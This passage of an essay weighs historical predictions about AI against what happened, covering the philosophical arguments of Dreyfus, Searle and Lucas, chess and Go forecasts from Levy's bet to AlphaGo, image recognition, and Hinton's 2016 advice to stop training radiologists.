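Some of the praise for Dreyfus now looks too generous. Armstrong and colleagues count as one of his insights the claim that computers could not deal with ambiguous language. That was easier to defend in 2014 than it is now, because large language models routinely work out what an ambiguous request means. They also credit him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, although a program at MIT had beaten him by 1967.

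### Did neural networks prove him right?

Dreyfus's defenders can answer that computers succeeded only when researchers gave up the explicit rules he had attacked. On this view, deep learning vindicates him because a neural network learns many faint cues from examples without anyone having to list them.

Parts of the 1965 paper support this. Dreyfus wrote that the traits by which people recognise a face may be too numerous to list and may depend on one another, and that the members of some groups share no single trait. People learn such groupings from good examples rather than rules. He also approvingly quoted Shannon's suggestion of a computer in which no single component has an easily described job. These ideas fit a neural network much better than any symbolic program.

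But Dreyfus did not think that learning would solve the problem. He rejected the idea that a computer might learn a language instead of following a programmer's rules, arguing that learning a language already requires the uniquely human abilities. He also knew of a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and evaluated its own tests for recognising letters, a small step towards what neural networks do now. He granted that it had partly solved the problem of finding useful features, but still classed machine recognition as rigid, brute-force enumeration.

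He blamed the machine as well as the program. He wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition", because it works with discrete, unambiguous pieces of information, and concluded that research should aim in the long run at "non-digital automata". Two years later, in a passage that Papert quotes, he repeated that the digital computer could not behave intelligently, though some other kind of computer might. A neural network running on ordinary chips is still a digital computer doing exact arithmetic in discrete steps.

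Dreyfus's defenders can draw one better argument from the paper. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device, including a brain, but said it would be solving equations about the device rather than processing information the way the device did. A neural network on a digital chip may be a simulation of this kind, in which case much of his theory of thinking could survive.

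He went on to say that such simulation was impossible in practice, because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time. He was thinking of the brain's chemistry, and the engineers of neural networks avoided the problem by leaving out nearly all of the chemistry. He deserves credit for seeing what symbolic programs lacked, but his forecast about digital computers still counts as "failed".

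### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the third kind of claim, that doing a task is not the same as understanding it. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) begins with a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person can infer that he didn't eat it, even though this isn't stated, and Schank's program could also answer questions of this kind. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understood the story.

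Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. He does not know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. He becomes so good at this that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so in his view it understands nothing either.

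A common objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the entire system, Searle argues, and still not understand a word of Chinese. Philosophers who don't share Searle's intuitions find this unconvincing.

Forecasters don't have to settle the dispute over the Chinese room, because the thought experiment assumes that the program performs perfectly, so no performance, good or bad, could count against its conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future. He was not predicting that they would answer badly, so anyone who cites the Chinese room as a reason to expect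 computers to fail at translation has misread it. Under the rules used here, Searle's claim is "not checkable".

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless draw three predictions from the intuitions behind it. One is that symbolic AI would fail because its supporters mistook labelled symbols for understanding, which is close to what Dreyfus had said. Another is that philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning would help people design better AI. They judge these two correct, citing the move away from symbolic AI. That move is good evidence for the first but weak evidence for the second, since researchers could have changed their methods without help from philosophers.

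The last of the three predictions is that a team building AI from brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than a team using standard programming on a computer. In 2014 it was too early to judge. Neural networks take some inspiration from the brain, but they run as software on ordinary chips, so the teams using conventional hardware are well ahead.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

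Unlike Searle, Lucas named something that people could do and machines could not, which was to see that the unprovable sentence described in section 1 is true. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he treats every machine as a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules, and concludes that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. He later described the argument as a scheme for constructing disproofs rather than a simple knock-down proof, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. The physicist Roger Penrose developed his own version in the 1990s.

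The weak point is the claim that people can see that the sentence is true. The sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and a machine can also prove that if its axioms are consistent, then the sentence is true. To do better than the machine, a person would have to know that the axioms are consistent, and that may be impossible to know for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Krajewski (2020), who criticises both men, accepts that Gödel's theorems imply that we cannot prove our own consistency. He also argues that Penrose relies on a further, unstated premise.

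Armstrong and colleagues find that Lucas also tacitly assumes a real program behaves like an ideal reasoner who instantly knows everything that follows from its axioms. A real program can overlook things and make mistakes, as mathematicians do.

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. According to the mathematician Roman Kossak, he argued that either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind or some mathematical problems are absolutely undecidable. Gödel believed both, but someone who accepts the either-or statement can consistently believe that the mind works like a machine and that there are problems no one will ever solve.

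The most reasonable testable claim here is that human mathematicians will prove some theorem that no computer can ever prove. It is more definite than the prediction in section 1 that self-reference will cause trouble, but it has no date. It is "still open" and will probably stay that way, because even if a machine proved a thousand famous theorems, there could still be one that only humans can prove. Section 7 covers what machines have proved so far.

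### Lighthill's deadline

The British mathematician James Lighthill usefully stated how long his doubts about AI were meant to last, which Dreyfus had not done in his paper. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, published Lighthill's report in 1973. McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council's head had asked Lighthill for a survey of AI to help the council decide which research to support. Lighthill worked mainly on the flow of fluids and, like Dreyfus, came to AI as an outsider. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

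In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) found some respectable work on automating particular jobs and on modelling the brain. He was much more critical of general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs, which were supposed to connect the two. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the same rapid growth in possibilities that undermined Simon's forecasts. He found that programs worked only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject.

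Lighthill admired SHRDLU, which could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but noted that even this slow conversation took a large computer and very sophisticated programming. He correctly expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider world.

Some of his other remarks are harder to score. He wrote that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach", which describes the state of the art in 1972 rather than making a definite prediction. He also expected AI to come close to splitting up over the next 25 years, as its parts formed stronger links with industry, psychology and neurobiology. Researchers did specialise, but he did not say how far apart they would have to move, so this forecast cannot be checked.

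Lighthill's best forecast was about general systems that learn. He reported that people who had studied the work usually concluded that highly general systems, able to handle a large body of knowledge by learning or organising themselves, should not be expected in the twentieth century. He agreed with them, and disagreed with scientists who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

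The century ended without a general system that learns to handle a large body of knowledge, so the verdict on Lighthill's forecast is "held". The forecast carried some risk, since able people were predicting the opposite. Lighthill declined to speculate about anything after 2000. If he had written "never", his forecast would have failed, because large language models fit his description of such a system.

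## Chess, Go and other games

Games are a good test of these predictions because they have fixed rules and a clear winner. Dreyfus thought strong chess depended on human abilities, such as noticing the important part of the board without checking all of it. Many early programmers also wanted machines to reason about moves as people do. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) call these programmers the emulation camp and their rivals the engineering camp. The engineering camp relied on computers' ability to calculate quickly and did not care whether a program thought like a person.

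### Mac Hack and the Levy bet

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". This was a fairly accurate description of the programs of the time, though people often retell it as a prediction. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. Dreyfus exaggerated slightly, since he had reported a few pages earlier that a program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" in 1957.

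In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Dreyfus. The game is weak evidence of the program's strength, because Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, describes him as simply a beginner. Hsu and colleagues provide better evidence, crediting Mac Hack as the first program to play as well as an average tournament player. Dreyfus's description was out of date within about two years, but he still told the story of the ten-year-old in his 1972 book. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found that story even less interesting than Dreyfus's own defeat.

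In August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh during an AI conference, the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy took half the bet, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half.

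Levy won the bet. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough, and in 1978 he beat one of the best, Chess 4.7, in Toronto. He lost 4–0 to a machine called Deep Thought in December 1989, so McCarthy's prediction took 21 years to come true instead of ten.

Hans Berliner, a chess expert who later built chess computers, also doubted Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. In a tribute reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalls laughing at it because he saw nothing in the program that resembled master-level play. Simon later told him that such predictions were important because they galvanised researchers, which may be a good reason to make them but isn't evidence that they are accurate.

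In these early disputes, the people who knew chess well made better forecasts than the founders of AI. They could see how far the programs were from good play. They had much less idea how fast the programs would improve, and until the 1970s they had little data to judge it by.

### Search depth and ratings

A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores each position at that depth, for example by adding up the values of the pieces, and works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. Programmers call one move by one player a "ply".

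In chess, each extra ply (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions to examine by about 38, the number of moves available in a typical position. Programs reduce this factor to about six with alpha-beta pruning, which means they stop examining a move once they find that another must be better. A computer therefore has to be about six times as fast to look one ply further ahead in the same time.

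In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply (a move by one side) a chess program searched added about 200 points to its rating, a number calculated from results against rated opponents. A player with a 200-point advantage scores about three points out of four. An average tournament player has a rating of about 1500 and a master 2200.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chess chip, writes in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that the Northwestern University programmers behind the Chess 4.7 family of programs thought their program played at a 1400 to 1600 level. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. The faster machine let it search a little further ahead, which made up for its poor judgement.

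The relationship between search depth and playing strength gave forecasters something to extrapolate. Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs, recalled in 2005 that he had roughly calculated in the early 1980s that world-class play would require searching 12 or 13 plies ahead. If he remembered correctly, this was an excellent forecast, because the machine that beat the world champion typically searched 12 plies ahead.

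### Forecasting Kasparov's defeat

Experts on a panel at a 1984 computing conference disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 a journalist asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought, a computer built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title.

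In 1990 Hsu and colleagues predicted that their next machine would beat Kasparov, "perhaps as soon as 1992". They planned to make it over 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought. Each extra ply of search requires six times the speed, so the new machine would search nearly four plies deeper, which would add about 800 points to its rating. Deep Thought was playing at about 2600, so the new machine would reach 3400, 500 points above Kasparov's best rating.

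Kasparov said that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion.) He argued that the best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses, and that human creativity must triumph.

The machine, by then an IBM project called Deep Blue, took longer than planned. It lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and Kasparov had been confident that he could withstand a machine five times as fast.

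Kasparov was right that chess computers had weaknesses, but he treated a good reason to expect a delay as a permanent barrier. He lost the first game in 1996, then changed his style and won the match. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu says that speed alone might not have been enough, because grandmasters learn from a computer's mistakes and exploit its gaps. Hsu's team therefore designed the chip to account for every known weakness of chess computers.

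The rule of 200 rating points per ply also overestimated the gain from deeper search at this level. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, enough to search just over three plies deeper. By the rule, it should have played at a rating of about 3200 and scored about five points out of six in 1997, but it scored three and a half. Six games are a small sample, but Thompson had already found in experiments with Belle that extra depth improved stronger programs less.

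A simpler method, extending the past rate of improvement, would have been more accurate. Hsu and colleagues report that the leading program passed a rating of 2000 in 1979, Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990. Ratings therefore rose by about 50 points a year in both periods. Deep Thought was about 350 points below Kasparov's level of about 2900, a gap that would close in seven years at that rate, in 1997.

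The prediction was exactly right partly by luck. Hsu's *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) reports that Deep Thought had a rating above 2650 over 25 games in 1988. A straight line from a rating of 2000 in 1979 to 2650 in 1988 rises by 72 points a year and reaches 2900 in about 1991. A short match is also a poor measure of who is stronger. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that the best program's rating first passed the best human's in 2006, on a Swedish list that does not include Deep Blue.

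So a careful forecaster in 1990 could have said that computers would overtake the champion between about 1991 and the mid-2000s. That range is wide, but much more useful than Kasparov's answer or the 1984 panel's disagreement. Another informal forecast, reported in the magazine Compute! (1990), was also fairly close. Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years, which was three years too early.

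Better software, as well as faster hardware, could have brought computers to Kasparov's level. Later experiments suggest that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would have played that well on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, when programmers did not yet know how to use the hardware so well.

### Hofstadter's bored chess player

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no chess program would be able to beat everyone. He thought some programs might, but they would have general intelligence and would not be "exclusively chess players". Asked for a game, such a program might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence requires the ability to step outside the system one is working in, and that nobody could confine a program with this ability to chess. He added that he might change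 his mind.

The prediction failed. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, notes that Deep Blue could only produce an extremely good next move, and could not say what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Davis nevertheless thought the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right", because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak. That evidence no longer held after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue a year later. Davis had added that his point would stand even if a later program won, since a reasoner who can think abstractly is far more adaptable than one who can't. That is plausible, but it is a claim about reasoning in general rather than about chess.

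In 1996 Hofstadter told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't, just as a machine can fly without flapping its wings. Six years earlier, Hsu and colleagues had written that some people would take a successful chess machine as proof that thinking can be modelled, and others as proof that chess does not involve thinking.

### Why Go was harder

After Deep Blue's win, many people who doubted machines turned to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 lines by 19 and each tries to surround more territory. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explains why Deep Blue's approach would not work for Go. A Go player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, and a chess player about 35. Looking four moves ahead involves about 1.5 million possibilities in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A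 computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look as far ahead for a single Go move as Deep Blue did in chess.

Even a program that could search many moves ahead in Go would gain little, because nobody knew how to score the resulting positions. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group survives, and experts judge this by recognising patterns that they find hard to put into rules. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said that a program would have to play "smart like a person".

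Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the newspaper that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. This was strong evidence that the programs of 1997 were weak, but it was not evidence of how quickly they would improve.

Ten years later Hsu disagreed with nearly everyone who worked on Go programs. In IEEE Spectrum he predicted that a machine using brute force would play at world-champion level within ten years. He expected better pruning to keep the number of positions manageable and faster chips to make the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. To score positions, the machine would work out whether each group of stones could survive and reuse the answers whenever the same local fight came up.

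By then other researchers had found a way to avoid scoring positions. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains this method, Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers first applied to Go in about 2005. From a given position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many times. If the random games after one move end in a win 73% of the time and those after another only 54%, the first move is probably better. The program then spends more time on the promising moves and the replies to them.

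Go programs improved quickly at first, then more slowly. By 2014 the program Crazy Stone could beat a top professional with a four-stone head start, which made it about as good as a very strong amateur. Programs were stronger at games with fewer possible positions than full-size Go, which has about 10¹⁷². They played checkers perfectly, which has about 10²⁰ positions, and played chess, which has about 10⁴⁵, better than any person.

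In 2014 Rémi Coulom, the programmer of the Go program Crazy Stone, was asked when a machine would beat a top player without a head start. He said, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like making predictions. A machine achieved this two years later, in 2016.

### How AlphaGo broke the trend

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) announced the Go program of the same name in January and noted that experts had thought such a program was at least ten years away. No earlier program had beaten a professional under regular tournament conditions, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

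AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added deep neural networks. One network learned from strong human players' games which moves were worth considering, so the search could ignore most of the 200 or so possibilities. Another learned from AlphaGo's games against itself to estimate which side was winning. Together they dealt with both problems that had made Go hard for computers in 1997.

Extrapolating the progress of Go programs would not have predicted this. Coulom's estimate was reasonable for someone who expected existing methods to improve gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues also hoped to progress by adding a little human knowledge to random play, and reported that attempts to have programs learn a game by playing themselves had not been effective. Go needed what Armstrong and Sotala call insight, while computer chess after the 1970s had advanced mainly by grind.

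In his tribute to Simon, Berliner described a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro that became a top player by playing millions of games against itself. He thought a neural network might do the same in chess, but doubted that anyone would try now that brute force had succeeded. In 2017 AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess through self-play and reached a rating of just under 3500, according to AI Impacts' reading of its creators' chart.

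Hsu got the date right, but for the wrong reason. AlphaGo did not use brute force, and it relied on the Monte Carlo methods that he had expected to play no significant role. His correct date is therefore weak evidence that extrapolating from hardware works. Fotland was closer on the method. AlphaGo picked out a few promising moves, much as Dreyfus thought human chess players do, but it did so on digital computers, which Dreyfus had ruled out.

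### Skill at games and general intelligence

Many enthusiasts were right that computers would win these games, but wrong about what would follow. Simon forecast a computer chess champion and, in the same speech, predicted that machines would soon handle the whole range of human problems. The New York Times wrote in 1997 that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". A commentator in the Washington Examiner saw "the terrors to come" in Deep Blue's human-looking play in the second game of the 1997 match.

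Hofstadter was sceptical about chess programs, but he too assumed that only a generally intelligent machine could play so well. Deep Blue could only play chess, and AlphaGo could only play Go. AlphaZero used a more general method that worked for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but it still needed a game with exact rules and a clear result.

Deep Blue's builders were more careful. In an interview for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (Horgan, 1996), Murray Campbell said that playing chess had no bearing on whether computers could think. His manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said the project was not AI at all. In his view, people call a problem AI only until they understand it well enough to reduce it to computation.

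In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) drew a more modest conclusion from the chess record. He expected machines to match people in more common skills over the coming decades, as general-purpose computers became more powerful than Deep Blue. This forecast has held up much better because it depended on growth in computing power, not on chess programs gaining other abilities.

In the table, "perhaps as soon as 1992" counts as a forecast for 1992, although the date is loose, because the team expected the machine to start playing that year. Coulom's forecast counts as "held" because a machine won within ten years, although his estimate was five times as long as it actually took.

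| Claim | Date | Verdict | Delay factor | Style of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: digital computers will have very limited success at chess and Go | 1965 | Failed (chess 1997, Go 2016) | None | Impossibility argument |
| McCarthy: a program will be able to beat Levy within ten years | 1968 | Came true late (1989) | 2.1 | Not stated |
| Levy: no program will beat him within ten years | 1968 | Held | None | Not stated |
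| Hofstadter: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | 1979 | Failed (by 2006) | None | Impossibility argument |
| Kasparov: no computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | 1988 | Failed (1988) | At most 0.07 | Not stated |
| Adams: a computer will be world champion within four years | 1990 | Came true late (1997) | 1.75 | Not stated |
| Hsu and colleagues: their next machine will beat Kasparov, perhaps by 1992 | 1990 | Came true late (1997) | 3.5 | Trend extrapolation |
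| Kasparov: a machine examining a billion positions a second will not beat him | 1990 | Failed (1997) | None | Impossibility argument |
| Hut: computers may need a hundred years or more to win at Go | 1997 | Failed (2016) | At most 0.19 | Argument from present failure |
| Hsu: a champion-level Go machine within ten years | 2007 | Held (2016) | 0.9 | Trend extrapolation |
| Hsu: brute force will produce that machine | 2007 | Failed | None | Trend extrapolation |
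| Coulom: a machine will beat top Go players in about ten years | 2014 | Held (2016) | 0.2 | Not stated |

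## Recognising images

A chess program starts with an exact description of the board, but an image-recognition program has to identify a bird in a photograph from a grid of numbers recording the colour and brightness of each tiny square. People do this at a glance but can rarely explain how. In the mid-1960s, researchers at MIT hoped to make a good start on the problem in a single summer, while Dreyfus thought it was beyond digital computers.

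### A summer project at MIT

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) assigned MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Their program was to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a list. In July it would only have to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August the workers would move on to objects with more complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet, and then to tools and cups.

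Papert planned to build only part of a vision system that summer and to recognise only a short list of objects, though people often retell this as a plan to solve computer vision. His goals for August were still far too ambitious. Programs could not name a wide range of everyday objects in ordinary photographs until about 2012.

The group planned to describe each kind of object in rules. A cylinder, for example, has one smooth, convex face and another whose four edges are two parallel lines and two parallel curves. A rule like this works if the program can find the edges. In an ordinary room, a shadow can add an edge, another object can hide one, and the outline of a cup changes when someone turns it. A programmer can write an exception for each problem, but there are too many problems to list.

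### Why Dreyfus expected failure

Dreyfus had attacked this kind of rule the year before. He pointed out that people can recognise a pattern that is crooked, incomplete, distorted or surrounded by clutter. They don't seem to correct the distortion first, because they can see that a letter is crooked while they read it. He also described patients with brain injuries who could recognise a triangle only by counting its sides and deducing what it was. These patients could not cope with everyday life, and Dreyfus thought digital computers were in the same position.

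Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whom Dreyfus quotes, agreed that the existing programs were poor but gave a different reason. No program could yet come up with its own features, the traits it looks for in a picture, so a human programmer had to supply them. Until someone overcame this restriction, they wrote, artificial intelligence would "remain tainted with artifice". Dreyfus thought even this might be too optimistic, because it assumed that finding features was the main problem. Selfridge and Neisser's diagnosis turned out to be better than his.

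### Networks that find their own features

The breakthrough came in a contest called ImageNet, which began in 2010. Entrants wrote programs to sort photographs into about a thousand categories, using more than a million pictures that people had already labelled. a9t9 (2014), a software company's blog, calls the sharp drop in errors in 2012 a turning point. That year's winner was AlexNet, a deep neural network built by two of Geoffrey Hinton's students. Smithsonian Magazine reports that it won by a large margin.

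During training, the software compares the network's answer for each photograph with the correct label and slightly adjusts the connections to make the error smaller. Nobody tells the network which features to look for. According to the photo-sharing site Flickr, which built a similar network, after millions of pictures the first layer might respond to short lines, corners and small arcs, and the next to circles and other simple shapes. Later layers might respond to eyes and beaks, and the ones after that to heads and wings. The network's output then goes through more than a thousand yes-or-no tests, including one for birds.

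This method let digital computers do what Dreyfus had ruled out. It works despite shadows and odd angles because the training photographs include many of them. The network keeps whatever features help it tell a bird from other things under all those conditions, so nobody has to write rules for the exceptions.

### The president's foot on the scales

Andrej Karpathy, a computer vision researcher at Stanford University, was gloomy about the field the year AlexNet won. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) discusses a photograph of Barack Obama playing a joke on a staff member. The man is weighing himself in a locker room while Obama, behind him, secretly presses on the scales with his foot.

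Karpathy listed what a viewer has to know to find the picture funny. Some of the people in it are only reflections in mirrors. The scales take up just a few white pixels, so the viewer has to infer what they are from the way the man is standing on them. The president is raising the reading by pressing on the scales with his foot, which the man can't see. People worry about their weight, so the man is about to be confused, and the onlookers are laughing because they know this. The picture is funnier because presidents don't usually behave this way. Karpathy concluded that "we are very, very far and this depresses me".

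This forecast cannot be checked, because "very far" gives no date and there is no agreed test of whether a computer understands a picture as a person does. His reasons are easier to assess. He doubted that a clever learning algorithm and much more data from images, video and perhaps text would be enough, and thought computers might also need bodies and years of experience in the world.

In May 2022 a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried the photograph on a new system called Flamingo. It joins an image network to a large language model and learns partly from web pages that mix pictures with text (*Flamingo*, 2022). Karpathy called the demonstration "not exactly convincing, but cute", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT*. Some of the answers were wrong, and the questions gave the system a lot of help. Karpathy still thought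 Flamingo was clearly on track to get the joke.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could explain why some other pictures were funny, as the newsletter Latent Space reported at the time. People were still better at this. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues tested AI models on New Yorker cartoons in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), and later added GPT-4. Judges preferred a person's explanation of the joke to GPT-4's in more than two thirds of cases, even though GPT-4 had a written description of the cartoon and did not have to interpret the drawing.

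Models have improved a lot since then, but the Obama photograph is no longer a good test. Karpathy's explanation of the joke has been on the web since 2012, so a model trained on web text could repeat it without working out the joke itself.

The evidence goes against Karpathy's suggestion that computers might need bodies. Flamingo and GPT-4 had no bodies and made their progress by learning from pictures and text. He was right, though, that finding suitable training data would be a central problem. Text contained a lot of what he thought was missing, such as how scales work and what embarrasses people.

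Karpathy's view of the field's progress soon changed too. His *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) reports "staggering improvements" in that year's contest.

### Five years to recognise a bird

In a 2014 cartoon from the webcomic xkcd, a man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether its user is in a national park. She says this will take a few hours. He also wants it to check whether the user's photo is of a bird, and she says she will need a research team and five years. The caption calls tasks like the second one "virtually impossible".

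Later that year, Flickr released a website that did both. It already had the technology, because its team had spent about a year on software that could recognise more than a thousand kinds of thing. According to explain xkcd's *1425*, Flickr said that the bird part had taken "less than 5 years to build". The programmer's estimate was therefore a fair description of the work, but it was out of date as a forecast because other people had largely finished that work by the time the cartoon appeared.

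In *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, Willison (2024) calls it "trivially easy" to check whether a photo shows a bird, and names several kinds of existing model that can do it. Telling thousands of kinds of bird apart takes more work. The Macaulay Library, a wildlife archive at Cornell University, says volunteers drew over two million boxes around birds in photographs to help train its software. In two years, the software went from recognising 400 kinds to over 8,000.

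### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He said people should stop training them immediately, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," a qualification that many later accounts leave out.

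The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction about what software would do from his advice about training doctors. Hinton was an expert on neural networks, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work, which he knew much less about.

The capability claim was that deep learning would do better than radiologists by November 2021. Gans quotes a 2025 article by Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models detect a single condition in one type of image. One model might check a chest scan for lung nodules, for example, but a different one would be needed to detect broken ribs. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Gans adds that the software does well where developers have enough clean data, but that such cases are a minority.

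The five-year claim failed because software was good at some narrow questions but not better than radiologists overall. The ten-year claim, whose deadline was November 2026, is harder to judge because AI has improved so much since Mousa wrote. For it to be true, a system would have to read the whole range of scans better than radiologists do.

The advice to stop training radiologists assumed that hospitals would soon need few new ones, and this prediction about adoption has clearly failed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000.

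The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. Training often takes five or six years, so the doctors who began in 2017 started to qualify in about 2022, when hospitals still needed them. A doctor who was in college in 2016 wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

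In May 2025, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together, with AI making the radiologists more efficient and accurate.

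This is a reasonable account of what has happened so far, but it doesn't justify the original advice. If he meant only image analysis, he had no good reason to tell hospitals to stop training people who also do much else.

### Why better software did not replace the doctors

Mousa reports that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Radiologists also supervise scans, decide how staff should carry them out, discuss results with other doctors and teach. If software halved the time they spend on diagnosis, their total work would fall by a sixth. If the number of scans then rose by 25%, and all their work rose in proportion, they would have about 4% more to do than before the software.

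Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a rise of that size did happen, with radiologists' caseloads growing by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans faster and cheaper to produce. Better software can therefore increase demand for radiologists as well as save them time.

Hospitals use AI to save time. A tool at the Mayo Clinic saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image she examines, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). One company sells software that drafts the conclusions of radiologists' reports, and its co-founder says it saves them nearly an hour per shift. A doctor remains in charge of the result in both cases.

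American rules also make it harder to replace doctors. The public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Developers need new regulatory approval when they retrain a model. Insurers are wary of automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm more patients than one careless doctor. Greater accuracy alone would not remove any of these obstacles.

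Gans and his co-authors had predicted much of this. In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, they listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overriding the machine when they had information it lacked. They were less sure that radiologists would fill those roles. They had looked at what radiologists do, which was a better guide to the future of the job than the accuracy of the software.

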